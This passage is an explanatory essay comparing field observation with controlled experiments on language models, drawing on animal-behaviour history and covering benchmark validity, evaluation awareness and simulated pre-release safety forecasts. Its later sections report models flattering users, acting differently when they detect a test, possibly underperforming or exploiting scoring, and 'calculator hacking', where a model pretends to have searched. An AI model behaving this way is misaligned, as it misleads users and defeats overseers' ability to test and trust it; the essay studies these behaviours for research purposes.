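# Field study of large language models, and how it differs from laboratory experiments

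## What field study means when the subject is a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, and companies build products around it. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a field study, researchers observe a model in the setting where people ordinarily use it, and intervene little or not at all. In a controlled experiment, they fix the conditions, change one factor and compare the results. In a field experiment, they randomly assign real users to different versions of a live product, then measure and compare what happens.

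Suppose some researchers suspect that a chatbot tends to agree with users who state a wrong opinion before asking a question. (The example is invented, but researchers do study this tendency, which they call sycophancy.) In a controlled experiment, they could write 500 factual questions, send each to the model with and without the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong, and count how often the answer changes. In a field study, they could read through real conversations, pick out those in which users volunteered a mistaken view, and see how the chatbot replied. If they worked for the company that runs the chatbot, they could also run a field experiment by switching a random half of the users to a version instructed to correct mistakes plainly, then comparing the two halves.

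### Internal, external and ecological validity

Internal validity is how well a study supports its claim that one thing caused another. It should be high in the 500-question experiment, because the paired prompts differ by a single sentence. It would drop if the researchers sent all the bare questions on Monday and all the ones with an opinion added on Friday, and the company updated the model on Wednesday. It is low in the conversation logs, because people who volunteer wrong opinions may also ask harder questions, and the difficulty could account for the bad answers.

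External validity is how far a finding holds outside the conditions that produced it. If the 500 questions are English trivia sent to one model, nobody can tell from them alone whether the result holds for tax questions, in Hindi, or for next year's model. Field studies do not automatically have external validity either, because one company's logs cover only that company's users.

Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a study resemble those of ordinary use. Someone in a dispute with a landlord tells the story over twenty messages, gets annoyed and pastes in the landlord's letter, rather than typing one line that ends in "I think the answer is X". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks (the standard question sets on which developers score models), proposes a simple check of whether a person would really use a model in this way. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026),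 in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, use a finer scheme from psychology that separates the content that goes into the model, the task it performs and the context of the exchange. The trivia experiment has unrealistic content, and its context is unrealistic too if the researchers call the model from a script instead of using the chatbot's app. Its task is more realistic, because people do ask chatbots factual questions.

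It is easy to confuse how closely a study resembles ordinary use with how well its results transfer to other conditions. The artificial experiment may still predict what happens to the tenant, if the model tends to give way across different settings. In *Lab versus field*, a teaching text on trials with human subjects, Collins writes that laboratory results have limited relevance for the field unless the behaviour is general across environments, stakes and subject pools. Even a perfectly lifelike study of one tenant may predict nothing about what happens to another.

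### Laboratory and field in the study of animals

Writers on language models take the distinction between laboratory and field study from research on animal behaviour. In the late nineteenth century, George Romanes explained animals' behaviour by imagining what he would have done in their place, and he described foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) traces the reaction against him. C. Lloyd Morgan held that researchers should not attribute a behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it, and Jacques Loeb later treated animals as automatons driven by stimuli.

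In the laboratory, Ivan Pavlov presented stimuli to dogs and measured their saliva, after surgery that let him collect it directly. B. F. Skinner put rats in a closed chamber with a lever and a supply of food pellets, and recorded how they pressed the lever. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Skinner did not see this narrow range of species and behaviour as a limitation, because he expected rats and people to differ only in degree of complexity, apart from language.

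Field study of animals developed separately from laboratory work. Konrad Lorenz, Niko Tinbergen and Karl von Frisch founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, in the 1930s. Lorenz, who watched geese, distrusted the laboratory and insisted on studying animals in natural surroundings. Tinbergen studied both sticklebacks in tanks and gulls in the wild. In 1960 Jane Goodall, living near chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, saw them use sticks to fish termites out of a mound. Scientists at the time thought only humans used tools, and some dismissed her as sentimental. Scientists now accept that chimpanzees and many other animals, including crabs, use tools.

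Each tradition made mistakes that the other would have caught. As Asterisk recounts, experimenters once laid tools for reaching food on the ground in front of gibbons, and the gibbons ignored them. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things off a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Observation alone misled people about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Crowds and a sincere owner had watched him for a long time, but only an investigation showed that he was reading the faces and bodies of his questioners.

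### The alpha wolf

People commonly cite the alpha wolf as a warning about studying animals in captivity, but they often get its history wrong. Some accounts, including *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade-Montixi and Kees, 2023), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, credit the American biologist L. David Mech with introducing the idea and later refuting it. Mech traces the idea to earlier work at Basel Zoo in a note on his website, *Schenkel's Classic Wolf Behavior Study Available in English*.

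That work is Schenkel (1947), *Expression Studies on Wolves*. Starting in 1934, Schenkel watched two packs, one after the other, with up to ten wolves in an area of about 10 by 20 metres. Every winter he saw violent rivalry within each sex, which ended in a rank order for each. The male and female at the top, his "alpha animals", held their position by constantly suppressing competitors.

Schenkel was fairly open about the weakness of his evidence. He wrote that the enclosure stopped the leading pair from leaving the pack at winter's end, as he believed wild pairs did. He also wrote that nobody had thoroughly studied wolf society outside captivity, and he referred readers to animal novels, including Jack London's, for an approximate picture. He mentioned only in a footnote that a wild pack might simply be two parents and their young.

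Mech helped spread the idea. In *Wolf News and Information*, another page of his website, he says it took hold at least partly because of a book he published in 1970, which stayed in print until 2022. Field observation later corrected it. In *Alpha status, dominance, and division of labor in wolf packs*, Mech (1999) reports on thirteen summers with a pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. He had got the wolves so used to him that he could watch from a metre away. The pack was a family in which younger wolves deferred to their parents, and he saw no contest for dominance in all that time. Zoo packs usually consisted of wolves from various sources that could not leave. Mech wrote that drawing conclusions about wild packs from them was like studying human family life in refugee camps.

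Mech grants that the rank labels probably fit the captive wolves, so the problem was the external validity of Schenkel's findings. The fights in Basel came in winter, but Mech watched wild wolves in summer, so his thirteen summers without such fights cannot by themselves rule out winter rivalry. He answers that most wild packs contain only one breeding pair, a claim that rests on many other field studies as well as his own.

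Schenkel observed without running an experiment, much as Mech did later. The enclosure misled him, or at least his readers, and an enclosure is part of the setting, not the method.

### Two scales

It helps to distinguish how much the researcher controls from how natural the setting is. Methodologists often put both on a single scale. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, arranges experiments along a spectrum of control, from the laboratory to field experiments in real-world settings, where the researcher can't control many factors. That is a fair summary of common practice, because control is easier to get in a setting the researcher has built.

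A recent study of language models used a field worker's method in an artificial setting. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants bodies on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left them there for thirty hours with no task and no human intervention. The assistants stacked towers, laid out patterns on the ground and bowled the rock at cubes they had arranged as pins. The researchers replayed the recordings and drew up an ethogram, the catalogue of behaviours with which an ethologist starts on an unfamiliar species. Their control was light, but the starting files did describe the assistant as curious and easily bored. They also ran five more assistants without that description. The setting was as artificial as Skinner's chamber, since hardly anyone uses a coding assistant this way.

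| Study | Researcher's control | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skinner's rats | High | Artificial |
| 500 paired questions sent to a model | High | Artificial |
| Schenkel's zoo wolves | Low | Artificial |
| Cloos and colleagues' island | Low once the run begins | Artificial |
| Random assignment of a chatbot's users | High for one factor, low for the rest | Natural |
| Mech's wild wolves | Low, after he had accustomed them to him | Natural |
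| Reading logs of real conversations | None over the conversations | Natural |

### What kind of subject a language model is

A model responds to its context, which is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. It handles that text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and computes a score z for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, so that token i gets

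exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. T is a setting called temperature. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4 at T = 1, then lowering T to 0.5 raises "yes" to about 0.69, and near zero the likeliest token wins almost every time.

Because a language model samples its output, the same input can give different replies, and a single conversation is one draw of many possible ones. A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviour. An experimenter who runs a prompt 200 times has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing a reply that comes up once in a thousand draws. A product that handled a million such requests a day would produce that reply about a thousand times.

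People who use a chatbot see only part of its context. The developer or operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. A memory feature may add notes from earlier conversations, and a search tool may add text from web pages. A "deployed model" is the model as users meet it, with these additions. Companies also update the model underneath a product, and they generally do not reveal which exact version produced a given answer. Two people who compare their experiences with the same chatbot may therefore have used different versions of the model, or the same version with different context.

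Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the product built around it. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the chat website and the API, the connection that other programs use to call a model directly. They asked each question five times by each route and sent matching requests within seconds of each other so that no update could fall between them. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were reached through the API. The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests and varied the temperature and other settings. These changes affected the scores but did not reliably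 close the gap.

The team could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, so it does not attribute the gap to any one layer. It also took its questions from benchmarks and turned off memory and, where possible, web search. The study compares the website with the API, but it does not test how either behaves with a returning user who has a year of saved notes.

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to work on a task. A surrounding program carries out each command the model writes, puts the result into the context and calls the model again. The full record of such a run, or of a conversation, is called a transcript. In the island study by Cloos and colleagues, the program wiped each agent's context every hour and kept only a folder of files in which the agent had written down events, beliefs and techniques. The thirteen agents in the main experiment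 started from an identical state but ended with different histories. Twelve recorded a way of combining a jump with a move, which is how agents got onto the raised platforms. The thirteenth never recorded it, never got onto a platform, and spent most of its thirty hours making pictures out of cubes. A researcher who had watched only that agent would have described the agents' behavior quite differently. Presumably, small differences in early sampling affected what the agents wrote in their notes, and the notes then influenced what they did in later hours.

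### The proposal for field work on language models

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for something like an ethology of machines. They observed that most people who study AI systems also build them, and that builders tend to ask whether a system does its job. They wanted behavioural scientists to ask broader questions, using both randomised experiments and observation, and to study algorithms together with the social environments they operate in. Their examples were news rankings, trading programs and driverless cars.

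Feuillade-Montixi and Kees brought the idea to language models in December 2023, under the name "LLM psychology". They argue that experiments and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal activations and circuits to explain its outputs, are not well suited to finding phenomena that nobody has thought of. An experiment needs a hypothesis to test, and interpretability researchers often need to know which behaviour they are trying to explain. Long, loosely directed contact with a model can reveal such phenomena, as Goodall's years at Gombe did with chimpanzees. They compare this progression from observation to explanation to astronomy, where Tycho Brahe recorded the movements of the planets before Kepler worked out his laws. They accept that closeness to the subject lets in the researcher's own bias. They also think that following up an observation takes unusually little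 effort with a language model, since a researcher can save the entire context behind an odd reply and run it again with changes.

Others have since argued for parts of this. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider attempts to find beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model by matching them to internal features or circuits. They judge these methods too fragile and want interpretability to rest on behaviour. This supports the claim that interpretability depends on behaviour, but only for questions about such mental states, and behaviour in a laboratory might serve as well as behaviour in the field. In *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes the writer Larissa Schiavo, who says that a good naturalist notices a recurring pattern, names it, and passes the question to people who build controlled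 evaluations or interpretability tools.

However, "exploration" may be a better word than "field study" for much of what Feuillade-Montixi and Kees have in mind, which is a researcher talking to a model at length and trying things out. The researcher writes half of every transcript, which is much more intervention than Goodall practiced, and the model's ordinary users are not involved. It is also doubtful that natural surroundings produce the surprises. Some of the agents on the simulated island, a wholly artificial setting, found an effective technique that the simulator's designers had not known it allowed. The researchers had set no task and kept watching, which may matter more for discovery than realism does. Realism matters for learning whether what they discover ever happens to users.

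According to a note on *Large Language Model Ethology*, the page where Feuillade-Montixi collects the essays from this research programme, about 80 percent of the planned series went unpublished because the author was not satisfied with it. The author promises further posts, including some that draw on later field studies.

### Where is a model's natural habitat?

Wild wolves still live in roughly the surroundings that shaped their species, so there is little question about what counts as their habitat. A language model is shaped in training and then used in a different setting, and researchers disagree about which of the two is its habitat.

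Developers first train a language model to predict how a piece of text continues, and Feuillade-Montixi and Kees treat this as the starting point for interpreting anything the model does. In their view, a chatbot's friendly character is a pattern that the model infers from its context, and a different context brings out a different character. They therefore object to studies that question a model as though it were a person filling in a form. They single out work in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked models whether they would endorse various political and religious statements. They argue that the model can already infer from the wording of such a question what sort of answer usually follows. Like the test that left the gibbon's tool lying on the ground, these questions suit humans better than the subject being tested.

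The other camp holds that a model's natural environment is among its users. Schiavo defines naturalism as watching subjects in their natural environment and taking notes, and Carrigan concludes that research on how models interact in real-world contexts has to take place in those contexts. He considers it a serious obstacle that models keep adapting to whoever is talking to them. A researcher who chats with a model supplies most of its surroundings, and so influences the setting much more than an anthropologist influences a village.

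Later training somewhat weakens the case for pure prediction. Developers also train chat models on conversations and on tasks that involve tools, so part of their training now resembles their eventual work. According to the essay, a chat model is even so still predicting, on a much narrower range of text. That may well be true, and it bears on how to explain a reply after the model has given it. It does not help researchers find out what a model does to a tenant's letter or a company's code. Those outcomes also depend on the system prompt, the memory, the tools and the person typing, so the relevant surroundings are those in which the model is deployed.

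Language models can be studied in many settings. In *The varied social lives of the LLM*, Carrigan lists places where someone might encounter one in 2026, including office software, search engines, voice assistants, a character that posts on a social media platform, companion apps that aim to create attachment, and coding agents. A model may flatter people in a companion app and be blunt in a code editor, even with the same weights, so a field study in one of these settings is primarily evidence about that setting.

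## Controlled experiments, and what their setting leaves out

A language model is a convenient laboratory subject. A researcher who calls a model through its API with an empty context can ask the same question a thousand times, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. A person would remember having answered the question before. The researcher can also request a dated version of the model, fix the temperature, write or omit the system prompt, and record all the inputs and outputs.

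### What the laboratory does well

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used these advantages to run choice experiments on four models. In one task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts, each with its own rate for converting points into money. The researchers told the model it would receive the money from one account, picked at random. Each simulated subject made 25 such choices at varying rates. The researchers scored how well the choices fitted a single stable set of preferences, with 1 for a perfect fit. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953.

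The researchers ran 100 simulated subjects on each model, then changed one thing and ran 100 more. Giving the model a persona, such as a mathematician, had no detectable effect on the scores. Putting all 25 choices into one prompt, instead of presenting them one by one, lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen, the two small models, but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Researchers could hardly isolate this effect using logs of ordinary use, because people who send 25 questions at once probably differ in other ways from people who send one at a time.

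Repeating a prompt also lets researchers estimate how precise a result is. If a model gives a certain reply with probability p, the share of n runs that contain it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a reply that comes up half the time, 100 runs estimate the true rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 runs to within about 3. This precision applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants, because they all come from the same weights.

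In a trial on people, random assignment spreads the differences between them evenly across the groups. Repeated calls to one model in an empty context have no such differences, so researchers instead randomise incidental features of the prompt, such as the order and labels of the options. These features can change the results. Lin describes a study in which models seemed to show humanlike preferences in dilemmas about whom to save. When other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. A factorial design addresses this by combining each version of the content of interest with each version of the features that shouldn't matter. With two scenarios, two orders and two sets of labels, researchers run all eight combinations and check whether the preference holds across them.

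Changing one thing at a time is hard, though. In another study that Lin reviews, researchers asked a model about a shopper's purchases and raised the price of a product from 5 to 8 dollars. They changed nothing else in the prompt, but the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had gone up too. As a result, its simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as the price first rose. The demand curve looked sensible again when the researchers explained to the model what they were manipulating, but this also told the model that it was in an experiment.

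### The same questions in people's own accounts

None of this shows how a model behaves in a product after earlier conversations with the same user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared the two settings directly. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants lived in the United States and were split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each logged in to their own account, pasted in prompts that the researchers had written, and copied the replies into a survey.

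The researchers limited the survey to thirteen prompts because people dropped out of longer versions in pilot tests. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as restaurants, haircuts, companies and academic majors. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark on basic moral concepts. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, which they call "offline" evaluation. Each API call was stateless, meaning the model had no memory of earlier exchanges.

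They also tried to imitate real accounts by simulating users in three ways. In the first, they placed a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, before the question. In the second, they used the WildChat history most relevant to the question instead. In the third, they gave the model a short profile of the person asking.

When asked to recommend companies, the stateless model named Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent. In people's own accounts, the figures were 35 and 37 percent. Replies to all nine recommendation questions varied more in the field than offline on each of the researchers' three measures. Of the simulated users, those with a written profile came closest to the field in variety, though they often exceeded it. Their recommendations may still have differed from those in real accounts, because quite different sets of companies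 can have the same amount of variety.

Answers to the medical questions also varied more in the field, and on one question real accounts returned all four options. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had chosen benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied offline, so these four questions cannot show how often a typical benchmark answer would change.

To limit costs, their larger benchmark test used only simulated users, ten of each kind, on 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more across users with a history or a profile than across repeated stateless runs. The extra variation was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated first from fifth place on a public leaderboard. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini with simulated histories gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Ten more stateless runs would also have produced some new answers, so part of that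 23 percent is sampling noise.

The study is good evidence that a score from stateless calls can misrepresent what users receive, but weaker evidence that personalisation is the reason. It compares bare API calls with personal accounts, which differ in the rest of the deployed product as well as the user's history. A third group, using the same website from fresh accounts with memory off, would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

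The study also isn't a field study in the sense of observing ordinary use. The researchers wrote the questions and paid people to paste them into their own accounts, so the participants weren't asking because they needed the answers. The researchers say that such evaluations fall short of authentic use. Both models are also several generations old, and memory features have changed since.

### The API and the chat website

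The later comparison of API and website by Wang and colleagues, on which Ho and Koyejo were also senior authors, comes close to supplying the missing group. The team turned memory off and used a new browser profile for each trial, so personal history could not explain a difference. It collected its data between March and May 2026. To keep the number of website queries manageable, it selected 858 informative questions from the 28,659 in six general benchmarks, and added smaller samples on social bias, factual recall and sycophancy.

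The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the gap varied widely. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and in a few of those the website scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, but only 75 percent on the website. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same through both on several benchmarks.

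Sycophancy showed the widest average gap between the API and the websites. The test uses posts in which someone describes a personal conflict and asks who was in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses the moral positions. A model that sides with the writer both times is probably flattering whoever is asking. Across the seven systems, this happened in about 21 percent of pairs through the API and 33 percent on the websites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were about 27 and 56 percent, while GPT 5.3 Instant's rate was slightly lower on the website. A team that tested only through the API would have misjudged the rate of sycophancy for most of these products, including some where it was twice as high on the website.

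Rankings carried over only partly from the laboratory to products. The researchers ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by both routes and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on the factual recall test, where scores ran from about 12 to 63 percent, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent. So a large difference between models in the laboratory probably persists in a product, but a difference of a point or two may well not.

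The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulating system prompts. This made the API's answers less repeatable, to about the same degree as the website's. However, across the five systems for which such prompts were available, the average absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The system prompt may therefore explain why the website's answers are less consistent, but not why they are less accurate.

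### How models recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of the product would not remove the observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by being studied. Researchers who study people and animals worry about this effect too, and Mech dealt with it by letting the wolves get used to him. A model has only its context to go on, so it cannot get used to an observer in this way. If the context reads like an exam, a model trained on a great many exams may recognise it as one. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is in a test, whether or not it then behaves differently. Researchers measure it by asking the model, by reading its reasoning or by examining its internal activations.

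Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ask the model, in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, for instance whether the exchange served a practical purpose or was meant to measure performance. Each answer vₖ counts as 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use", and the transcript's score is the average over the K questions:

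P(eval) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ.

The researchers then compute AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly drawn test transcript a higher score than a randomly drawn real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Twelve models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

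These numbers depend partly on which model produced the real transcripts used for comparison. When six models judged one another's coding sessions, all six rated those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, even though all the transcripts came from real use. Using another company's logs as the real transcripts can therefore change the ranking of the models under test.

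The wording of the question also affects whether a model identifies a test. When GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks, it almost never called them tests if asked about the motive behind the exchange, but did so about nine times in ten if asked where the transcripts came from. It is not obvious which answer shows whether the model recognizes a test. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet found a way to check.

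Researchers can avoid suggesting to a model that it is being tested by reading what it writes anyway. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, in what is called a chain of thought, and a second model can search it for remarks about being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says the comparison is between an early and a late checkpoint, saved copies of the model from different points in its training. He adds that some of the training meant to make o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behave better at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

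Li and colleagues say Anthropic reported an even larger increase, from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they do not show that either company's model suspects a test more often. Both sets of figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Models that do not reason in writing mention being tested in under 1 percent of cases.

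Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, so researchers can look there for a difference between tests and real use instead of relying on what the model writes. They record the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that comes out high for tests and low for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied this method to six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, and the best probe for each reached an AUROC above 0.7. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish copies from every stage of training, the signal was present before any chat-assistant training. It grew stronger when the developers trained the models on example conversations, then stayed level.

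A signal that early suggests that the probe partly detects the style of exam questions, which a model could represent without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. Researchers test whether the signal affects the model's replies by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model is running. In the Olmo models, the effects of steering grew with every stage of training, including the later stages in which the probe found no stronger signal. So how well researchers can detect evaluation awareness in a model is at least partly separate from how much it affects the model's output.

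### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can tell a test from an ordinary conversation may still answer the same way in both. If its answers do change, it might behave better than usual because it expects a grader, or worse because it concludes that no real person will be harmed. It might also underperform on purpose or exploit the task's scoring script.

The most direct evidence on whether knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour comes from telling the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values slant their answers, took a task that showed such a slant and added a sentence before every prompt, stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The models then mentioned being tested more often, and the slant shrank greatly. Without the sentence, most models gave little or no clear sign of suspecting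 a test. The researchers infer that hidden awareness did not cause the original slant, since a model that already knew would have had no reason to react to the sentence. That seems reasonable, but telling a model that a prompt is "designed to test your behavior" is also a fairly strong hint to behave well. The experiment shows that an announced test can change behaviour, but it does not establish how much an unannounced one does.

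Evidence from ordinary tests is mixed. A March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, about joint work with Apollo Research, stated that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how often a model complies with a request depending on whether it believes it is being observed. Only five models had a gap above 1 percent. The same paper cites work from 2026 in which the awareness that models expressed had a limited effect on their behavior.

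These findings are compatible if the effect is concentrated in certain models and certain kinds of test. They do mean that a 20 percent awareness rate does not imply a 20 percent error in the result. Estimating the error requires comparing the same model's behaviour in a test and in use, and until recently hardly anyone outside the companies could see how models behaved in use.

### Tests built from real traffic

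Developers can respond by building tests from real conversations. In December 2025 Williams, Raymond and Carroll described such "production evaluations" on OpenAI's alignment blog. They took real conversations between users and an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, turned this into a forecasting method and checked the forecasts against what happened after release.

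Suppose model Y is live and model X is about to replace it. The researchers draw a random sample of conversations with Y and cut each off after one of the user's messages. X writes the next reply. Automated auditors look through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Then another model flags the replies that show each category c of misbehaviour, using a fixed grading prompt for that category. The share it flags, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast for r_c(X), the share it will flag once X is live. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

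The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the company automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and anything with a file attached.

The method works well by the measures of evaluation awareness. The researchers compared real GPT-5.2 traffic with a range of traditional public and private tests of alignment, mathematics and coding.

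| What the researchers counted | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate GPT-5.2, asked directly, classed the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning turned to how someone was overseeing or scoring it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three counts, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. Some of the 5.38 percent are understandable mistakes, since users do try out models for fun and paste in their homework. The comparison is limited because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun, whereas in a real forecast the new model's context contains earlier replies it did not write. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of real conversations and found that the original model's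 identity still accounted for 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. It is unknown whether this remaining influence ever changes a candidate model's behaviour.

To test its forecasts for GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories, including sexual content, harassment and lying about tool use. It registered its hypotheses and a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered revised predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the outcomes.

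In 13 cases across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, was right in 7. Predicted and actual rates also correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well.

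The team also compared the simulation with a tougher baseline, a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the team's main hypothesis failed. The baseline was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8. The team reports that it found and corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and that both corrections made its method look worse.

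The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the simulator, the rates still differed from those in production. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The same audit, applied in retrospect, would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

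Tools are the hard part of such a copy. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When a judge model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time.

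Simulations miss most rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of producing it. Old conversations also cannot contain uses that people will invent for a more capable model, or requests that depend on a feature the old product lacked.

Outside researchers lack access to private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat could stand in for it. OpenAI reports using five of its models to generate new final replies to roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations. For the three models in the forecasting study, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Using the WildChat estimates to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 64 percent of the time. WildChat is therefore usable as a rough guide, even though its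 chats date from 2023 and 2024. Those chats came from ChatGPT, however, so the method may work less well for another company's models.

Even with perfect data, the simulation stops after one reply. The person who wrote the last message never reads the new answer, so they cannot object to it, believe it or act on it. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve estimates of how often a model misbehaves. But those estimates count only what is in the model's replies, and replaying old conversations cannot measure how the replies affect people.

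## Conversation logs analysed at scale

A stored conversation includes the user's response to the model's answer, whereas a replayed one ends with the model's new answer. The user may thank the chatbot for its advice about a breakup, argue with it, or come back later to say that they regret sending the text they had discussed. Chatbot companies store many millions of conversations, far too many for people to read, so researchers now use language models to do most of the reading.

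### How researchers study a large log

Anthropic's current method goes back to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which described a system that sorts conversations with Claude into a browsable map of topics without showing them to the analyst. The aim was to find uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for, which a test with a fixed list of questions can't do.

Researchers start by drawing a random sample of either conversations or single replies. If one conversation contains 40 replies and another contains 2, both have the same chance of selection when researchers draw conversations, but the long one is about twenty times as likely to appear when they draw replies and then remove duplicates from the same conversation. Either choice is reasonable, but percentages from the two kinds of sample aren't comparable. Tamkin and colleagues drew a million conversations from about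 a week in October 2024 to describe what people generally do with Claude, and drew replies to compare languages. They left out business customers.

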